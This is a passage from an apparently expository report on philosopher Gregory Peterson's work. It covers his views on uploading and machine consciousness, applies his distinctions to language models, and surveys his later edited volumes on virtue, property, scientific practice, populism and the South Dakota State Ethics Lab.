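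He expects theologians to object that this is religion disguised as science, and he thinks they have a point. But he doesn't want them to stop there, because they too promise to transform people and so need to know the science.

Peterson is more worried that readers might conclude from the forecasts that human beings are "nothing but" sophisticated computers. He says this is a short step, but it would be a mistake to take it. If engineers built a computer that could do everything a person does, they would have shown that there is more than one way to do those things, not that people do them the way the computer does.

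Peterson had a stronger objection available and didn't use it here. The hope of uploading depends on something like functionalism, the view that only the organisation matters. But if functionalism can't explain consciousness, a computer might hold all of a dead woman's memories and habits with no one there to enjoy the paradise. Even a conscious copy might not be enough. If a technician started up the backup while the woman was still alive, two people would remember her childhood, and the original would still die. To offer her survival, Kurzweil has to show that the copy would be *her*, not only that it would be conscious.

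Herzfeld objects on different grounds. She thinks people who want to merge with computers have an incomplete idea of the person because they see a person as something that performs functions. Following Karl Barth, she finds the image of God in relationships with God and with other people. She could make this objection even if uploading worked perfectly. Peterson's remark about social beings suggests a similar view, but he doesn't develop it into a criticism of Kurzweil.

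### Could a machine have a mind?

Peterson's most direct answer to whether machines have minds is in the June 1997 article. He calls consciousness the core of what we mean by "mind" and says that a machine "may reason and perceive but is not conscious", so it has no mind. He gives no argument that machines aren't conscious. A few pages later he says that artificial intelligence raises the questions of whether machines are conscious and how anyone could tell, but he sets both aside. His flat denial is probably best read as a remark about the machines of the time.

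In the December primer, Peterson grants that chips, or even wheels and gears, can store the same information as neurons. This doesn't commit him to functionalism. Chips could have any mental state that consists only of processing information, but to conclude that they could be conscious, one must also assume that consciousness consists only of that, which Peterson doubts.

Peterson explains this doubt with an example in the June article. He hears piped music in a shop but doesn't recognise it as a fugue by Bach because he isn't paying attention. His ears and brain have processed much information about the music without his becoming conscious of what it is. So even in a human brain, processing information isn't always enough for consciousness.

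A functionalist can accept the example and say that consciousness is one particular kind of processing. Peterson mentions Bernard Baars and Fred Dretske, who had both proposed this. If either was right, a machine that did that kind of processing would be conscious. Peterson says only that functionalists have not yet solved the problem, which is a reason to wait before accepting their theory but not much of a reason to call it false.

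By 2004 Peterson was explicitly reserving judgment. In his reply to Spezio, he said that *if* functionalists can't account for consciousness, we need another account. He had none to offer, so he could "only propose a prudent agnosticism". He thought this kind of resistance might even lead cognitive scientists to new research.

Peterson doesn't mention that if nobody knows what makes a brain conscious, nobody can be sure that a computer isn't conscious. The undiscovered principles that his deep physicalism leaves room for might apply only to living cells, or they might apply to some computers too. So he can consistently say that he sees no good reason to call a computer conscious, but he can't consistently be certain that it isn't.

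His treatment of apes causes more trouble, because if reason and language are evidence of consciousness in a bonobo, as Peterson suggests in the primer, they should be at least some evidence of it in a computer. He could answer that bonobos also have brains much like ours, and we know that ours are conscious. That is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the similarity between the brains and much less on the hundreds of words that the apes learned.

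### His distinctions and a present-day language model

Peterson's distinctions are easier to test on a present-day language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text. He didn't discuss such models in these works, so the application of his ideas that follows is this report's own.

A language model fits what Peterson says about information and materials, because engineers can run the same model on different makes of chip and get practically the same answers. It can usually identify which sense of "blue" a writer intends. Dennett's intentional stance is also useful, since people can often predict what the model will do by assuming that it wants to answer their question. In 1997 Peterson described Deep Blue, seen from that stance, as having thoughts and goals only about chess. A language model seen in the same way has them about almost any subject. But Dennett also applied the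 stance, half jokingly, to thermostats, and he never meant it to show that a system is conscious.

Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. It learned to write from people who often describe their feelings, so it could produce the same descriptions whether or not it had any. A functionalist would want to know whether the model is organised in the right way. Peterson doubts that organisation is enough, so he would have reason to withhold judgement even if he knew how the model was organised.

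The comparison with apes matters more now than it did in 1997. Apes were then ahead of computers in both language and similarity to the human brain, so Peterson could leave open which was better evidence of consciousness. A language model now has a far larger vocabulary than any bonobo, but it has no brain cells and shares no evolutionary history with us. Whether the model or the bonobo has the stronger claim to consciousness therefore depends on whether language or a brain like ours is the better evidence.

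His description of artificial intelligence as modest is badly out of date. AI systems now write software and discuss almost any subject, and the Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Machines are now a much stronger challenge than apes to anyone who bases human uniqueness on ability. But Peterson denied that machines have minds because he thought they weren't conscious, and a high score at paid work doesn't show whether a system is conscious.

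Peterson has no known publications on the risks of AI, its regulation or alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend), so his views on these subjects are unknown. The biography on Akademibokhandeln's site doesn't mention AI among his recent interests.

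## Edited volumes and the move to ethics

Peterson co-edited *The Routledge Companion to Religion and Science*, a large reference work published in 2012, with James W. Haag, a lecturer in philosophy at Suffolk University, and Michael Spezio, who had criticised Peterson's account of freedom in 2004. Peterson wrote the chapter on animals, while other contributors wrote about machines. Over the next ten years he edited three more volumes with colleagues, and by the last of them he was writing mostly about democracy.

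Peterson's early articles are nearly all about Christian theology, but the *Companion* covers many religions. In several sections, a scientist or other specialist introduces a subject, and scholars of particular traditions then discuss it. For example, Aubrey de Grey discusses the prospects for postponing ageing medically, and three other contributors consider longer lives from Buddhist, Daoist and Christian perspectives. Spezio introduces the cognitive sciences. The 55 chapters also include work on Judaism, Islam and American Indian thought.

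Peterson's twelve-page chapter, *Animals and Christianity*, is in a section on non-human cognition. The section's title includes artificial intelligence, but all four chapters are about animals. Haag and his co-editors cover machines at the end of the book, along with transhumanism, the movement to improve or extend human life through technology. Herzfeld and Robert Geraci both have chapters there. Geraci writes about "transhumanist salvation", the religious tendency that Peterson had noticed in Kurzweil and Moravec.

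### Habit and character

Brill published *Habits in Mind* in 2017. Peterson edited it with Spezio and two psychologists, James Van Slyke and Kevin Reimer. Bielfeldt, his other critic in the *Zygon* symposium, contributed a chapter called "Virtue is Not in the Head".

Peterson and colleagues ask what part habit plays in a good character. Traditional writers on virtue gave it a central place, but recent scholars had paid it little attention. The editors distinguish "mere habits", such as biting one's nails, from *habitus*, a more sophisticated kind of disposition. A generous person may also act without much deliberation, but she notices who needs help and what kind. Peterson returned to the point in *Scientific Practice and Democratic Virtues* (2021), where he complains that the English word "habit" suggests something thoughtless. Aristotle used the word *hexis* for a disposition that works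 in accord with reason.

Peterson also wrote a chapter on the "situationist challenge". Situationists doubt that character explains much of what people do, because small changes in a situation can have large effects. If they are right, it isn't clear what a theory of virtue is for. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson found that most seminary students in a hurry walked past a man slumped in a doorway, even if they were on their way to give a talk on the Good Samaritan.

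Peterson, Michael Berhow and George Tsakiridis briefly answer this kind of doubt in their introduction to *Engaging Populism* (2022). They accept that psychologists can bias people's judgements without those people noticing, but say that some traits last and that people can learn to avoid particular mistakes, such as the gambler's belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. They also say that simple rules of thumb work only in specific contexts. A situationist would say the same about kindness, so their answer needs more evidence about character itself.

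### Virtue as harmony between reason and emotion

Peterson gives a fuller account of virtue in *Scientific Practice and Democratic Virtues*. He begins with dual-process models of the mind, in which psychologists distinguish explicit thinking, which a person can consciously follow, from implicit processes, which reach consciousness mostly as intuitions or emotions. Psychologists tend to study cases where the two conflict, as when someone decides to do one thing and does another. Peterson thinks the two work together in a fully virtuous person, and he calls this "harmonic processing".

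On Peterson's account, a truly courageous woman can defend a colleague against a bully without having to argue herself into it, because experience, stories and other people's examples have already trained her emotions. She also regards standing up for people as part of who she is, so her courage is more reliable than an occasional flash of anger. And she can judge when to speak and how.

One might object that a terrified person who defends the colleague anyway is at least as brave. Peterson could reply, as Aristotle would, that self-control is admirable but falls short of complete virtue.

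Peterson had earlier used Damasio's card players to argue that people need emotions to make decisions. Here he points to studies in which damage to the circuits joining emotion and reasoning badly impairs judgement, and he extends the argument to scientists. Frustration may lead a novice to give up on a problem, but an expert often finds it motivating.

His method is also similar to that of *Minding God*, where he used the sciences to narrow the options in theology. Here he uses psychology to revise Aristotle, whose own psychology he calls insightful but "in important respects premodern".

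### Property and fairness

*Property Rights in Contemporary Governance* (State University of New York Press, January 2019) has the least to do with Peterson's earlier subjects. He edited it with Staci Zavattaro, a scholar of public administration, and the economist Ann Davis. The three met in 2014 at a six-week National Endowment for the Humanities summer institute that Davis led at Marist College in Poughkeepsie, New York. The roughly thirty scholars who attended called it "Property Camp".

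The group began with the philosopher John Searle, who holds that institutions such as property depend on public declarations. On this view, someone owns a particular Volkswagen because other people accept certain statements about it, which the vehicle registry can confirm. Some participants objected that people also reach important understandings without words, and asked whether land was property before there were laws and courts. Others brought up the human body, which Locke treated as the property of the person themselves, though slaveholders treated enslaved people's bodies as their own property. The group also questioned Searle's view that negative rights, such as the right to private property, are easier to enforce than positive rights, such as the right to adequate food.

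In the book, Zavattaro and colleagues ask how different ideas of property affect the way people govern. The contributors write about water rights, rising seas, drones and nineteenth-century French financial regulation. The introduction opens with a woman who starts a bakery with loans and online donations. She works in a rented kitchen and sells through a free website, so other people own much of what she depends on.

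In his chapter on intellectual property and fairness across borders, Peterson offers what he calls "a capabilities account". Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capabilities approach, in which one judges a social arrangement by what people are actually able to do and be. Someone who takes this approach would judge a drug patent partly by whether sick people in poor countries can get the drug.

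### Does science make better citizens?

In *Scientific Practice and Democratic Virtues*, Peterson mainly argues that scientific training can also make people better citizens of a democracy. He distinguishes democratic virtues from civic ones. A patriot can be devoted to a dictatorship, so ordinary patriotism is only a civic virtue. A democratic patriot would be committed to democratic institutions at home and abroad.

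The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that this kind of patriotism is possible. He thought people make sacrifices for a particular community, and that liberal principles can't inspire the same loyalty. Peterson replies with the example of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, a French village whose people risked their lives to save Jews from the Nazis. They were living out their community's principles, which shows that people can be loyal to a community and to principles at once. However, the villagers were protecting refugees rather than democratic institutions.

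Peterson takes his account of science partly from MacIntyre, who described a practice as a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and its own rewards. A beginner may play chess to win a prize, but an experienced player usually values the game itself. Peterson thinks science is a practice in this sense. Scientists need curiosity, perseverance and creativity to do it well. They also need the courage to defend unpopular results, and honesty, because other researchers can waste years on invented data.

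Peterson expects people to carry these virtues into other work. Someone who has absorbed the norms of science would be embarrassed to write inaccurate minutes of a meeting, and some people with scientific training go on to government jobs. But he expects this effect to be modest, and he considers the ability to resist cognitive biases more important.

Here he relies on the "wisdom of the crowd", which the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet first formalised. Suppose three people vote independently on a yes-or-no question. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority has about a 65 per cent chance, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority has only about a 35 per cent chance. Both effects get stronger with more voters. A shared bias can therefore make the majority much less reliable, because it makes individual voters less accurate and leads them to make the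 same mistakes.

Peterson doesn't think biases are always harmful. If he woke up on a train in Europe and saw Greek signs, he would reasonably conclude that he was in Greece, not on a film set. Biases cause trouble when people rely on their existing beliefs in the wrong circumstances, and education doesn't necessarily help. Highly educated people can be more polarised about climate change, apparently because they are better at inventing reasons for what they already believe. Dan Kahan and his colleagues found that people with a trait the researchers called science curiosity were more open to information that contradicted their views.

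Peterson needs evidence that scientific training makes people curious, but Kahan's finding doesn't show this, because curious people may be more likely to study science. A study would have to follow students through their training and compare them with similar students in other subjects. Peterson also mentions studies suggesting that medical students lose some of their emotional empathy during training, so a demanding education can also weaken a good trait. He acknowledges that his claim about politics needs more research and describes his point as "primarily conceptual".

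### Populism and the intellectual virtues

*Engaging Populism* (Palgrave Macmillan) applies similar ideas to a political movement. Berhow and Tsakiridis both teach at South Dakota State. Peterson and colleagues prefer to define populism as a "thin" ideology that divides society into a corrupt elite and a true and noble people. A politician can combine this with almost any economic programme, so the definition fits both Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Marine Le Pen in France. It also helps explain why voters sometimes let an elected populist restrict the press and the courts. Voters who think the elite has already rigged the system may see these institutions as part of the rigging.

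The editors ask whether populist movements reflect the success or failure of particular intellectual virtues, such as curiosity, open-mindedness and humility. Philosophers disagree about what makes these traits virtues. Ernest Sosa and John Greco count any trait that reliably produces true beliefs as a virtue. Linda Zagzebski also requires the right motive, and she holds people responsible for their intellectual character. If a citizen keeps trusting bad sources, Sosa can say that she lacks a virtue whatever her motives, while Zagzebski would also ask whether the citizen is to blame.

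The editors avoid assuming that populists are especially foolish. People who reject expert advice may simply lack some facts, and the experts may have vices of their own. But the editors cite one study that found an association between populist attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories, and another that found more opposition to vaccines in European countries with more support for populist parties. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence, because the people who vote for those parties may not be the ones who refuse vaccines.

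In a chapter of his own, Peterson argues, with several qualifications, that intellectual virtues help a democracy make better judgements. He worries that populists who see politics as a struggle between good and evil can damage the institutions where people learn these virtues. Philip Tetlock found that experts on politics and economics predicted events no better than well-read amateurs, which is a difficulty for Peterson's argument. Peterson replies that Tetlock didn't measure virtue, and that a humble expert would refuse to forecast without good grounds. This is reasonable, but he would need a separate test of humility, because otherwise he could explain away any expert's failure as a lack of humility.

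Peterson wrote another chapter with Spezio and Güneş Sevinç, a researcher on meditation and social behaviour, about the activists who occupied Gezi Park in Turkey in 2013 to stop its destruction for private profit. The three explain the protests partly by "virtuous autonomy", an ordering of the self that lets people pursue authentic goals and resist harmful control by others. In 2004 Spezio had pressed Peterson on whether people could ever have decided otherwise. The activists could have this kind of autonomy even if earlier causes determined their decisions, so Peterson and Spezio could write about it together without settling that disagreement.

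### The Ethics Lab

The populism book grew out of a workshop that the Ethics Lab held in September 2019 with support from the South Dakota Humanities Council. The philosopher Heather Battaly and the political scientist Kirk Hawkins were the main speakers, and student assistants helped run it.

South Dakota State University's *About the Lab* describes experiment broadly, including both trying out ethical theories through philosophical reflection and empirical research on cooperation and on moral attitudes and behaviour. The lab also supports public forums. The page mentions no particular experiment, so the workshop and the book are better evidence of what the lab has done. In *Scientific Practice and Democratic Virtues*, Peterson relies on other people's experiments, as he did in *Minding God*.

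According to the university's *Ethics Courses at SDSU*, the lab hires one to four students a year as teaching and research assistants, though the page lists seven for 2017–18. Their subjects have included psychology, political science, microbiology and electrical engineering. The university's ethics courses include one on data ethics and an honours course on experimental ethics.

The biography on Akademibokhandeln's site describes Peterson's recent work as moral and political philosophy and experimental ethics. His move to ethics was gradual. *Habits in Mind* still had theology in its subtitle, and the collection that includes the chapter *Scientific Practice and Democratic Virtues* came from a centre for theology and science. But Peterson says little about religion in that chapter, except that scientists may sometimes have to choose between their principles and the commitments of people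 who share their faith.

The same biography lists grants and fellowships from the Templeton Foundation, the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, but not their subjects. One clear connection to the endowment is its 2014 institute, although Davis led it and Peterson was a participant. The author notes in *Engaging Populism* list him in 2022 as Professor of Philosophy and Religion at South Dakota State and director of the Ethics Lab.
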